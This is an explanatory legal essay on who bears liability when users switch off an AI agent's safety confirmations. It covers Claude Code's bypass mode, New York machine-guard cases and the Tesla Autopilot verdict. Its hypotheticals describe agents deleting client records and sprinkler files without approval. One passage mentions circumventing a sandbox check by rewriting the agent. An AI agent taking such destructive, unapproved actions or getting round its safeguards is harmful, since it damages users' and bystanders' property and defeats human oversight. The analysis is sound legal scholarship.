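# Liability when users switch off an AI product's default safety confirmations

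## What it means to switch off a safeguard, and how the law divides a loss

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands, or sending data over a network. Many agents stop before a risky step, such as deleting a folder, and ask a person to approve it. This prompt is called a safety confirmation. Many vendors (the companies that make and supply these products) let users turn the prompts off. If the agent then deletes the wrong folder, the loss could fall on the user who changed the setting, the vendor that supplied it, the deployer (the business that put the product to use for its staff or customers), or the person who owned what was deleted.

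For example, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Interactive sessions now usually start in an "auto" mode instead, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode, bypassPermissions, drops nearly all checks. The first time a user starts an interactive session with that mode enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog asking the user to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. The dialog doesn't appear in later sessions once the user has accepted.

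Suppose a developer clicks through that dialog in March, and in June the agent deletes a directory of client records. Nobody approved the deletion itself, but the developer had agreed in March to let the agent act without asking. The central dispute is how much weight that earlier choice deserves, and courts were arguing about versions of it for decades before coding agents existed.

### Four ways for a safeguard to be missing

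Bypass mode is an off switch, a vendor-supplied setting that turns a safeguard off until someone turns it on again. Other vendors, including the data company Snowflake, supply off switches too. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a "Bypass Approvals" setting that removes manual approval for its agent's file edits, terminal commands and database queries. Snowflake warns that destructive changes remain possible and "you just won't be asked first".

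An override is narrower than an off switch because it sets a safeguard aside for only one action or moment, after which the safeguard works again. For example, when the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the user can open a list of recent blocks and approve that action. The difference matters as evidence because a person who overrides a safeguard has at least had the chance to look at the particular action, while a person who switches it off has decided on actions that nobody has seen yet.

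Circumvention means defeating a safeguard that the maker gave the user no means to turn off. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage. A developer who rewrote the program to make it start anyway would be circumventing that safeguard. The vendor is in a better position here because it supplied no switch, though it may still have had reason to expect the attempt.

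Other protections are off unless the user turns them on. Claude Code users can write "deny rules" that block chosen commands in every mode. They can also turn on a strict version of the sandbox. Without it, the agent may retry a command outside the sandbox. A user who does neither has not disabled anything, so any complaint against the vendor has to be about the default it chose.

One product can contain all four, so "the safeguards were off" describes most accidents poorly. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code normally shows a prompt or refuses when it recognises a command that would delete the user's home directory, and Anthropic provides a separate setting that removes that prompt too. It is more useful to know which safeguard would have prevented the harm and who disabled it or left it off.

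### Whose loss it is

The user chose the settings, usually has a contract with the vendor, and may have clicked "accept" on a warning, so the user's carelessness counts against their own claim. A deployer's customer typically knows nothing about the settings but has a contract with the deployer, which may cap what the deployer owes. A bystander, an injured person who neither used the product nor chose its settings, usually hasn't agreed to anything.

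*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recounts that in the 19th century, a rule called privity largely limited claims against a product's maker to people who had a contract with the seller. Early in the 20th century, a New York decision about a defective car, *MacPherson v. Buick*, rejected that rule, and afterwards a driver or even an injured pedestrian could sue the manufacturer. California courts now treat anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable as a "user" of the product when deciding who can sue. So a dialog that one person accepted gives the maker weak protection against a claim by someone who never saw it.

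### Negligence, defects and warnings

These claims belong to tort law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines as the body of rules on remedies for wrongful or injurious acts that harm people or property. The most familiar tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. A user can be negligent by leaving an agent unattended, a deployer by letting staff run it on live systems, and a vendor by designing the switch carelessly.

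Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts developed the doctrine in the mid-20th century for mass-produced goods, whose buyers had no way to inspect the factory. Whether AI software counts as a "product" is disputed. Sharkey thinks it should, given the scale of harm it can cause. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects courts that see AI as socially useful to apply a negligence standard to its makers instead.

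The defect most relevant to an off switch is a design defect, a flaw in the maker's plan for the product that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. American courts use two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, set out in the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. That consumer is a hypothetical reasonable person, and judges reserve the test for products about which ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations. The test is hard to apply to an agent with its prompts off. Anyone who picks bypass mode presumably expects edits without approval, but it is much less clear that they expect the agent to empty a shared drive. A judge might conclude that ordinary consumers have no settled expectation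 on the point.

The risk-utility test has jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have adopted. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. California lets an injured person rely on either test. Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), list consumer expectations as one factor to weigh, along with several others: how severe and how likely the harm was, what the warnings said, whether a safer design was technically feasible, what it would have cost, and how far it would have interfered with the product's performance.

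This second test suits off switches better because safer alternatives are easy to name. A vendor could keep one prompt for irreversible deletions, or make the switch expire after an hour. Any remaining prompt can interrupt people who chose the mode to avoid interruptions, but Claude Code's backstop for home directories partly addresses this problem. In the terminal, the prompt waits two minutes, and if nobody responds, the program denies the command and the agent continues working. An injured person suing a vendor that has no such backstop could offer Claude Code's as evidence that the design is feasible. Massachusetts jurors may consider industry practice, but it isn't conclusive either way.

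In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker did not give adequate notice of a danger or how to avoid it. Under the Massachusetts instructions, jurors consider whether an average user would understand the warning, whether it fairly conveyed the nature and extent of the harm, and whether it was forceful enough. A maker need not warn of dangers that are obvious or that the injured person already knew about. California also has a defence for "sophisticated users", people who knew or should have known of the risk because of their training or experience (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense*, 2023). Both rules would weaken the claim of a professional programmer who launched the agent with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

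But a good warning does not by itself defeat a design claim. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a manufacturer that could have prevented serious harm by a slight change in design cannot escape liability just by warning about the danger. An acceptance dialog is a warning that the user clicks to accept, so a vendor that relies on one may still have to defend the design of the setting that turns confirmations off.

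Vendors will also argue misuse, but this defence is narrower than many user agreements suggest, because a maker has to plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong or careless use that it could reasonably have predicted. In California, misuse defeats a strict liability claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury; otherwise, it can reduce the award. A vendor that built and documented an off switch can hardly claim that it did not foresee someone using it. Vendors have more room to argue misuse when a user circumvents a safeguard. They also have more room to argue substantial modification, a related defence that can free the maker from a design claim when a change made after sale makes a safe product unsafe.

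Massachusetts has a harsher rule for some users. People there sue over defective products through warranty claims, and a user recovers nothing on such a claim if they actually knew the product was defective and dangerous, used it unreasonably anyway, and were hurt as a result. The maker must prove each of these elements. A developer who accepted Anthropic's dialog plainly knew the mode was risky, but that is different from knowing that its design was defective.

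The claim also depends on causation, and in Massachusetts the jury decides whether the harm would have happened without the defect. Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them because there are so many, makes this a real obstacle for claims about missing prompts. If jurors believe that the developer would have pressed "yes" regardless, the claim fails. When a bystander sues, a vendor may also argue that the user's choice broke the causal link between the design and the injury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) reserves that argument for later conduct that a reasonable person would find highly unusual or extraordinary, and a jury charge from the New Jersey Courts keeps a maker liable where it could reasonably have foreseen what the third person did. A vendor would have difficulty showing that choosing an option from its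 own menu was extraordinary.

### When the loss is only money

Tort law often does not cover deleted files. Under the economic loss rule, a person generally cannot sue in tort for a purely financial loss caused by someone else's negligence, at least where there is no related physical injury or property damage. Lost profits are the standard example, which the Supreme Court used in a 1997 opinion available on FindLaw. The Court also explained there that its earlier *East River* decision had treated damage to the defective product itself as economic loss.

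*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) gives the two usual justifications. When the parties are strangers, courts fear unlimited liability, because one careless moment can cost thousands of businesses money and the damages could bankrupt even a rich company. When the parties have a contract, courts want them to bargain over remedies beforehand and not turn to tort law afterwards. For software, the combined effect is close to immunity. Claims have gone forward where faulty code burned a patient's heart, stalled a truck in an intersection or silenced a baby monitor's alarm, but Musser classes the accidental deletion of information, along with computer shutdowns and leaked data, as purely economic injury. Vendors also protect themselves with contract terms that disclaim or limit liability, and courts routinely enforce those terms even when the customer had no chance to negotiate.

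The economic loss rule varies from state to state. Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* calls it both the most important and the most confusing recent development in American tort law. Florida confines it to product liability cases. In the lawsuits over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota reviewed the law of eleven states and found that in six of those states the rule did not bar the claims at the outset.

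For the developer in the June accident, this suggests that any claim depends on the contract with Anthropic and whatever limits it contains. The clients whose records vanished are worse off against the vendor. They have no contract with it, and in many states they probably have no tort claim for lost data either, though a bystander who was physically injured would be in a strong position. That leaves the clients to pursue the developer's firm.

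### Dividing $1,000,000

Suppose an agent running with its confirmations off deletes the files that control a warehouse's sprinklers. The valves open, and water ruins stock worth $1,000,000. A jury finds both the user and the vendor negligent. It assigns 60% of the fault to the user for leaving the agent unattended, and 40% to the vendor for a design that let users switch off the confirmation even for such a deletion. How much the vendor owes depends on who owned the stock and which state's law applies.

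| Owner of the stock | Rule | How the rule works | Vendor owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Pure comparative fault | The award shrinks by the user's share of the blame | $400,000 |
| The user | 51% bar | A user with more than half the blame recovers nothing | $0 |
| The user | Contributory negligence | Any carelessness by the user defeats the claim | $0 |
| A bystander | Several liability | Each wrongdoer pays only its own share | $400,000 |
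| A bystander | Joint and several liability | The bystander may collect everything from one wrongdoer | Up to $1,000,000 |

Most states now apply comparative fault when the victim was careless, dividing the loss by each party's percentage of blame. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), which the law firm updated in June 2026, lists ten states with the pure version, among them California and, for most claims, New York. Twenty-five bar recovery once the user's share of the blame reaches 51%, and ten more bar it at 50%. A user with half the blame would therefore recover $500,000 in Ohio and nothing in Colorado. Michigan's bar, though, covers only non-economic damages such as pain and suffering, so a user with 60% of the blame could still collect $400,000 for the ruined stock. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the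 District of Columbia keep contributory negligence.

These figures are for a negligence claim. Some states do not apply the same scheme to product liability, but California courts have reduced strict liability awards by the injured person's share of fault since *Daly v. General Motors* in 1978, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024). In the states with a bar, a user who is 49% at fault gets $510,000, while one who is 51% at fault gets nothing. A jury's view of the decision to switch off the safeguard could easily change the user's share by that much.

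Suppose the stock belonged to the shop downstairs, which did nothing wrong. The shop can claim the full $1,000,000, but the user has no money. Under several liability, the shop collects $400,000 from the vendor and goes without the other $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the vendor can end up paying all of it and must then try to recover $600,000 from the user through a claim called contribution. The same firm's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), also updated in June 2026, lists fourteen states with pure several liability and seven with pure joint and several liability. The other twenty-nine mix the two, typically making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of fault reaches a set threshold. If that threshold were 50%, a vendor at 40% would owe only its own share.

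All four contributory negligence states are among the seven that keep pure joint and several liability. In those states, the same vendor, 40% to blame for the flood, would owe the user nothing but could owe the shop downstairs the entire $1,000,000. Alabama also generally bars contribution between wrongdoers unless they have a valid indemnity agreement, so a vendor there that wants to recover the user's share needs to have put indemnity in the contract before the accident.

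## Removed machine guards: the New York cases, 1980 to 2019

Between 1980 and 2019, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided a series of cases about missing safeguards on factory and farm machines. In each of the main cases, an employer or owner had chosen to do without a safeguard and someone else was hurt. Most of the injured people were employees. They sued the manufacturer partly because workers' compensation, the insurance system for injuries at work, generally bars them from suing their employer.

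### A hole in the safety gate

In October 1971 a plastic moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, who was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulds with a gate and fitted interlocks, switches that let the machine run only while the gate was shut. But Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, and the gate left no way to pull the cord through, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's clear plastic window. The machine still ran when the gate was closed, but a worker could now reach through the hole.

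Reed-Prentice knew about the practice. Its representatives had visited the plant shortly before the sale and seen older machines with the same hole. Plastic Jewel asked for a gate that would suit its product. Reed-Prentice refused in a letter to change the design and complained that the customer had "completely flaunted the safeties". A jury assigned 40% of the blame to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel.

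In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals threw out that verdict. It held that a maker is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, when someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the maker's hands and the alteration causes the injury. This is the substantial modification defence. The court measured the maker's duty at the time of sale, when the gate was intact and would have made the accident impossible. Robinson had not shown any flaw in the gate itself. He argued that Reed-Prentice should have foreseen what his employer would do, but the court considered foreseeability irrelevant once a buyer consciously bypasses a built-in safety feature.

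Foreseeability still matters for ordinary misuse. The court's example was a screwdriver. Its maker must expect people to pry open cans with it and must make the shank strong enough for that. But the maker does not have to design "a product that is impossible to abuse".

Judge Fuchsberg dissented. He pointed out that this was the fourth machine Plastic Jewel had bought from Reed-Prentice, that the first three all had the same hole, and that the machine could not make the company's product without one. According to expert testimony, dual hand controls would have cost $200. These controls stop the machine unless the operator is pressing two widely spaced buttons. A different kind of gate would have cost $400 to $500, and the machine itself sold for $28,000. Fuchsberg thought Reed-Prentice was negligent in supplying a dangerous machine to a customer it knew would misuse it, much as a person is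 negligent in giving a child a loaded gun. He also thought it should have warned the workers.

His facts expose a weakness in the majority's reasoning. A machine that cannot do its buyer's job until the buyer breaks the guard is hard to call safe for that buyer when sold. But the rule survived, and later plaintiffs have had to find ways around it.

### A guard made to come off

Pablo Lopez drove a forklift in a paper warehouse. In June 1975 a roll of paper fell from a raised pallet onto his head and left him quadriplegic. His forklift had come with an overhead guard, but his employer had removed the guards from two of its eight forklifts so that they could enter trucks with little headroom. A company rule restricted those two to truck work, but on the day of the accident Lopez was driving one of them when he was told to unload a pallet from a stack in the warehouse.

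Clark Equipment, the forklift's maker, asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. The trial judge agreed that the guard's removal was enough to rule out Clark's liability. In 1985 the New York Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, disagreed. It held that because the guard was easy to remove and the forklift could do more without it, a jury had to decide what purposes the forklift was meant for and whether it was reasonably safe for them.

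The Court of Appeals affirmed this in a very short opinion, *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). It distinguished *Robinson* because Plastic Jewel had destroyed a key safety feature, whereas there was evidence that Clark had purposefully made the forklift usable without its guard. Later courts have treated *Lopez* as creating an exception for removable guards to the substantial modification defence.

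The exception only gave Lopez a chance to persuade a jury. Jurors could still decide that a removable guard was a sensible design. They could also blame Lopez, and for an accident in 1975, any contributory negligence would have defeated his claim.

Justice Rubin, who dissented in the Appellate Division, asked what Clark should have done differently. The likely answer was an interlock that stopped the forks from rising above the driver's head while the guard was off. Rubin thought *Robinson* ruled out any duty to add such a backup, but acknowledged that New Jersey recognised one where workers have to remove a guard frequently in normal operation.

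Later New York decisions reached different results. In *O'Bara v. Piekos*, which concerned a saw without its chain brake, the court repeated the rule that when a maker means a product to be usable without a key safety feature, a jury decides whether the product is reasonably safe. But in *David v. Makita U.S.A., Inc* (1996), the Appellate Division dismissed a claim that a saw's blade guard should have been permanent, because the maker had deliberately made it removable. The New York Appellate Digest's *Absence of a Safety Device Which Would Reduce the Functionality* describes a similar ruling about a table saw that injured a user. The court found that the saw was not defective for lacking an interlock to stop it from running without its guard, because the interlock would make the saw unusable for some work.

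These rulings are not easy to reconcile with *Lopez*, since removing the forklift's guard also had a legitimate purpose. The cases may differ in how much the proposed alternative would have restricted the machine's use. The interlock proposed for the saw would have prevented all work without the guard, while the alternative proposed for the forklift would still have let it enter trucks.

### The missing label on the meat grinder

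Luis Liriano was also 17. He had recently immigrated to the United States and had worked at a supermarket for one week when a meat grinder caught his hand in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but the guard came off while his employer, Super Associated, owned the machine. The grinder had no warning that it needed one. A federal judge dismissed all of Liriano's claims except failure to warn.

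On appeal, the federal judges asked the Court of Appeals whether that claim could survive when the substantial modification defence would defeat a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the court said it could. It reasoned that the arguments against requiring manufacturers to design for foreseeable alterations are absent or weaker in warning claims. The New York Court of Appeals' *1998* year in review described the holding broadly, as a duty on manufacturers to warn against foreseeable, dangerous modifications to their products.

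Hobart still argued that everybody knows a meat grinder is dangerous. In the federal appeals court's final decision, *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (2d Cir. 1999), Judge Calabresi answered that a warning can alert people not only to a danger but also to a safer way to do what they want to do. A "steep grade" sign adds little on a visibly steep road, but a sign pointing to a detour gives drivers a choice they didn't know they had. Similarly, a worker might understand that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that guards exist or that he can ask for one.

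Hobart also objected that Liriano had no evidence that a label would have made a difference. The Second Circuit held that he did not initially need any. If an omission is negligent because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury happens, the defendant has to produce evidence that the omission made no difference, and Hobart produced none.

The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to Super. In a second trial limited to Liriano's own conduct, jurors assigned him one-third of the fault. If the original ratio applies to the remaining two-thirds, Hobart's share of the total is about 3.3% and Super's is about 63.3%.

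In their paper *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) attacked the federal decision. Bowbeer was an in-house lawyer at the manufacturer 3M. They noted that Liriano could not read English, that the grinder had lost an earlier label telling users to keep their fingers out, and that someone had to destroy three rivets to remove the guard, which had apparently stayed in place for more than 30 years. They thought the court had no basis for presuming that one more label would have prevented the accident. This is a fair criticism of the presumption as applied to Liriano, but a less convincing argument against a duty to warn, because Hobart began putting warnings against removing the guard on new grinders in 1962, just after it made this one.

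Judge Newman, who agreed with the outcome in the Second Circuit, had a different worry, that liability for failing to warn could in theory discourage manufacturers from supplying guards. A manufacturer that supplies a guard might be liable for failing to warn about removing it, while one that never supplied a guard might not be. Newman doubted that this would discourage guards in practice, because a warning label is cheap and some manufacturers want to prevent severed hands regardless of liability.

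### The alarm that the buyer declined

In September 1988 a school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver for Huntington Coach, in the company's parking yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed, but *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* records that Huntington had chosen not to buy it for its ten new buses. The company feared that neighbours would complain about the noise, so it told drivers to sound the horn instead.

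The Court of Appeals ruled for the manufacturer in 1999. It held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer is thoroughly knowledgeable about the product and its use, and actually knows that the safety feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
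3. Given the product's range of uses, the buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without the feature in the buyer's own planned use.

The court reasoned that Huntington knew its yard, drivers and neighbours better than the manufacturer did. The company's president made the decision, and Scarangella had no say in it. A buyer's informed choice can therefore defeat a design claim by someone who had no part in that choice. This gives a manufacturer considerably more protection than a warning that only the buyer saw.

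Defendants cannot always show that these conditions are met, though. In a later New York case, an employer testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was available for the truck he bought, which left the first condition in dispute. In *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (2009), a warehouse worker was injured by a dock leveler, a platform that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. According to the Federalist Society's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses*, the judges held by four votes to three that the conditions were not met, and they revived the worker's design and warning claims. The majority accepted that the leveler was dangerous in normal use without a device to hold the trailer in place.

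In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), the court had to decide whether a rental company could count as the knowledgeable buyer. Elias Fasolas had rented a Bobcat loader, a small construction vehicle with a front bucket, to clear land on his family's property. A nine-foot tree still rooted in the ground slid past the bucket into the open cab and crushed him. The rental company, Taylor, had not bought a door kit, which would have cost $800 to $1,000 on a machine priced at about $22,000. The jury found Fasolas blameless, awarded $1 million, and assigned 50% of the fault to Taylor and 25% to each of two Bobcat companies.

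The trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on Scarangella's conditions and had told jurors to consider whether the loader was safe for "the rental market". The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial against the Bobcat companies. It saw no reason to exclude rental companies from Scarangella automatically, because they can learn what their customers plan to do and refuse rentals for unsuitable jobs, and they have an incentive to be careful because injured customers can sue them. The court also feared that a special rule for rentals would force Bobcat to supply every safety device for all 150 of the loader's attachments. But it did not find that Taylor met the conditions, and it said that Bobcat was not entitled to win on them without a jury.

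Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the exception made sense only when the person weighing the risks either uses the machine or controls how others use it. Huntington could give orders to its drivers, but Taylor had no control over what a weekend gardener did after a five-minute explanation. She also doubted that Taylor knew enough, because testimony from its two employees suggested that they learned about the door only after the accident, and Bobcat's delivery checklist did not mention it by name. She thought the manufacturer should remain liable and could use its contracts to make rental companies explain the equipment to customers. The majority agreed that control is relevant but did not think it decisive.

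### A shield that wore out

Jessica Bowers was 16 in October 2004 when her stepfather, Gary Hoover, asked her to steady a post hole digger, a tractor-powered drill for setting fence posts. Her jacket caught in the rotating driveline, which severed her right arm. Several years earlier, the digger's owner, a grape farmer named Peter Smith, had removed the plastic shield meant to cover the spinning parts.

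Smith used the digger for 1,000 to 2,000 posts a year. On the deepest holes he drove it so far down that the shield hit the ground. The shield kept breaking off, and he bolted it back on with larger and larger washers until it would no longer stay attached. He didn't buy a replacement because he expected it to break too. After the accident he bought one for $40 and installed it in half an hour at most.

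The companies that distributed and sold the digger argued that it was safe when they sold it and that Smith made it dangerous. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals rejected this argument and upheld the verdict against them. A defendant that relies on substantial modification must first show that the product was safe when sold, and it cannot do so if the safety device was itself defective, even if someone later removed the device.

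Bowers had evidence that the shield was defective. One of the manufacturer's engineers admitted that the shield sometimes touched the ground in field tests, yet nobody had tested how much ground contact it could withstand. The shield's maker had hit a frozen shield once with a weight and pushed one once with 270 pounds of force. Bowers's expert proposed a steel shield, or a built-in guard that would stop the digger from working if removed. The court accepted that owners must maintain their machines, but it would not require them to "continually replace defective safety components", even if the parts were cheap.

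The jury awarded $8,811,587.29. It assigned 35% of the liability to the distributor, CNH America, 30% to the manufacturer, SMC, and 2% to the dealer, so the companies that made and sold the digger bore 67% in total. It assigned 30% to Smith and 3% to Gary Hoover. Smith and SMC had settled during the trial, so these percentages do not show what each party finally paid.

The decision does not show whether the shield alone would have produced the same verdict. Jurors also heard that a protruding nut and bolt had snagged the jacket, and the court held that the evidence supported a finding that either or both features were defective. The judges added that the case might have come out differently if the shield had been reasonably designed but expected to wear out. They also said they were not departing from *Robinson*, under which a maker is not responsible when someone destroys a sound safety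 feature, however foreseeable that was.

Judge Smith, the only dissenter, thought the court had left little of the defence. The digger was safe with its shield in place, and the farmer had ignored prominent warnings against running it without one. Smith argued that every design claim alleges careless design, so a defence available only to careful makers is worthless. But the majority's version still protects a maker whose safeguard was sound and whose only alleged mistake was failing to anticipate that someone would destroy it, which was Reed-Prentice's position.

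### Which machine does an off switch resemble?

An off switch is closer to the forklift's removable guard than to the hole in the moulding machine's gate. The vendor builds and documents the setting because some customers want to work without interruptions. Using it destroys nothing, and the safety confirmations can be turned back on. The court confirmed in a footnote in *Hoover* that a plaintiff can defeat the substantial modification defence by showing that the maker purposefully made a product usable without a safety feature. A vendor would therefore struggle to have a design claim dismissed in New York merely because a user had chosen bypass mode.

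Circumvention, such as rewriting Claude Code to start in bypass mode where it normally refuses, is better compared to the hole Plastic Jewel cut in its machine's guard. Under *Robinson*, the vendor would have a strong defence to a design claim even if it knew people were doing this. It could still face a claim for failing to warn them.

The New York cases all involved bodily injury, so the economic loss rule did not bar them, but it might bar a claim by a firm that has lost only its files. A plaintiff who gets past that rule must still show that the design was unreasonable. The vendor could adapt the table saw argument and say that if nobody can switch the prompts off, the agent cannot work unattended overnight, which is one of the main reasons to use it. The plaintiff would do better to propose something like Justice Rubin's forklift interlock, which would have restricted only the dangerous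 use. The software equivalent could be the single prompt kept for irreversible deletions, or a rule that bypass mode works only inside a sandbox.

The meat grinder case suggests that a good warning would also point to a safer way of avoiding interruptions, such as running the agent in a sandbox. A dialog that only asks the user to accept responsibility is like the "steep grade" sign. The warning also has to reach the right person. The Second Circuit, following the state court, asked what Liriano knew, not what his employer knew. Suppose one employee turns the confirmations off on a shared machine, and a colleague later starts a task expecting the agent to ask before deleting anything. The first employee's acceptance does not warn the colleague. A notice in every session that confirmations are off would do so, as a label on Hobart's grinder could have warned Liriano.

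Still, a vendor that is liable only for an inadequate warning may not owe much. Hobart's share of the liability was 5% even before the second jury blamed Liriano, while the companies in *Hoover*, where the design was defective, bore 67%.

### When the customer is a knowledgeable business

Scarangella's conditions give vendors their best defence against design claims. If a bank's engineers turn off confirmations for agents that work on disposable copies of its systems, the bank can hardly deny knowing about the safeguard, since it was on until they disabled it. An agent confined to those copies is probably not unreasonably dangerous without confirmations, and the bank knows what its systems contain far better than the vendor does.

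A court would have to extend the rule slightly, because Huntington declined to buy an extra while the bank disabled something it already had. The extension seems reasonable, since the rule depends on who was better placed to weigh the risk. Deliberately changing a default is also better evidence of a real decision than leaving a box unticked on an order form.

The court excused the manufacturer because of "a well-considered decision by the buyer", so the defence is weaker when the company that bought the product made no such decision. An example is a junior developer who turns confirmations off to save time when company policy requires them. Vendors could reduce this problem by letting only an administrator unlock the off switch, which would also leave a record of who weighed the risk.

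It is less clear how the rule applies to people outside the company. Judge Rivera stressed in *Fasolas* that the people at risk in Huntington's yard were almost all its own employees. A company has good reasons to consider dangers to its staff, but it may care less about outsiders such as the shop downstairs. The majority reasoned that rental customers could sue Taylor, which gave Taylor a reason to be careful. That reasoning works for software only if the deployer can pay damages. A deployer that sells an agent-based service to the public is in a position much like Taylor's, and under *Fasolas* its knowledge might protect the vendor even though its customers never saw the settings.

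### Can too many prompts be a defect?

Bowers's case suggests an argument about approval fatigue. Like Smith's shield, a prompt that appears every few seconds may fail in ordinary use long before anyone turns it off, and turning it back on would only restart the process. The user's lawyer could argue that the vendor's design was already defective before anyone turned the confirmation off, because it could not withstand normal use.

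The comparison is imperfect because Smith's shield no longer protected anyone when he took it off, and the court emphasised that he was not adapting the digger to suit his own needs. A confirmation still works for anyone who reads it, so a developer who turns it off to save time looks more like Plastic Jewel. Anyone relying on Smith would need evidence that the prompts had already failed, such as records of users approving nearly every request, including dangerous ones, within a second or two.

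Vendors are well placed to record how people respond to their prompts. A vendor that did so and then left a failing design unchanged would be harder to defend than SMC, which never tested how its shield would hold up against the ground.

The same records could weaken the plaintiff's case on causation, because they suggest that one more prompt would have changed nothing. The plaintiff therefore has to compare the product with a better safeguard, as Bowers's expert did when he compared the plastic shield with a steel one. For an agent, the obvious candidate is a system that rarely interrupts users, so that they still pay attention when it asks them to confirm an irreversible action.

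### Other states put more weight on foreseeability

New York's treatment of deliberate alteration favours manufacturers more than that of some other states. In *Fahey v. Rockwell Graphic Systems*, a Massachusetts appeals court noted that New York and Missouri decisions protect the maker when someone consciously bypasses a safety feature, whereas liability in Massachusetts depends on what was reasonably foreseeable. In *Brown v. U.S. Stove Co.*, New Jersey's highest court criticised the New York approach.

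The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, also makes foreseeability central. Judge Rivera's dissent in *Fasolas* quotes its test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The removal of a guard can be one of those risks. The Restatement also rejects the old rule that an obvious danger cannot be a design defect.

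These differences matter most when users circumvent a safety check. Suppose instructions for defeating one of an agent's checks circulate widely online, and the vendor knows about them but does nothing. In New York, *Robinson* would probably defeat a design claim if the check was sound when the vendor released it. In Massachusetts, the vendor's knowledge could help the claim reach a jury. For an ordinary off switch, the choice of state matters less, because the removable-guard exception lets New York plaintiffs overcome the defence.

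## Tesla Autopilot: the Benavides verdict and its appeal

Unlike a factory guard, which is usually either in place or missing, driver assistance can be partly overridden. A person can take over one function while the car keeps performing another, as happened before a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to Insurance Journal. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and Tesla has appealed.

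In 2019 Autopilot's two main features were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The Society of Automotive Engineers, which publishes standards for the industry, classes Autopilot as Level 2, meaning the driver must watch the road and remains responsible even while the car steers.

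### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts and decided which claims could go to trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). George McGee had owned his Model S for about three months. On the night of 25 April 2019, he was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road a few miles from his home. Tesla limited the cruise control to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control without switching it off, so it would have resumed its set speed as soon as he lifted his foot.

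The dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake, and the car continued to steer. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator.

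About 66 seconds passed between the braking alert and the crash. The only other alert Judge Bloom recorded in that time came when Autopilot shut itself off, 1.65 seconds before impact. Tesla later counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. Both counts could be right, because Tesla's count starts about nine seconds earlier. Neither count includes a warning to McGee about the junction or the Tahoe.

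The parties agreed that Autopilot was still on to some degree. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down, and Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether his override had disabled automatic emergency braking and longitudinal control, the part of Autopilot that controls speed and braking. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, a robotics professor, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. Judge Bloom left the dispute to the jury.

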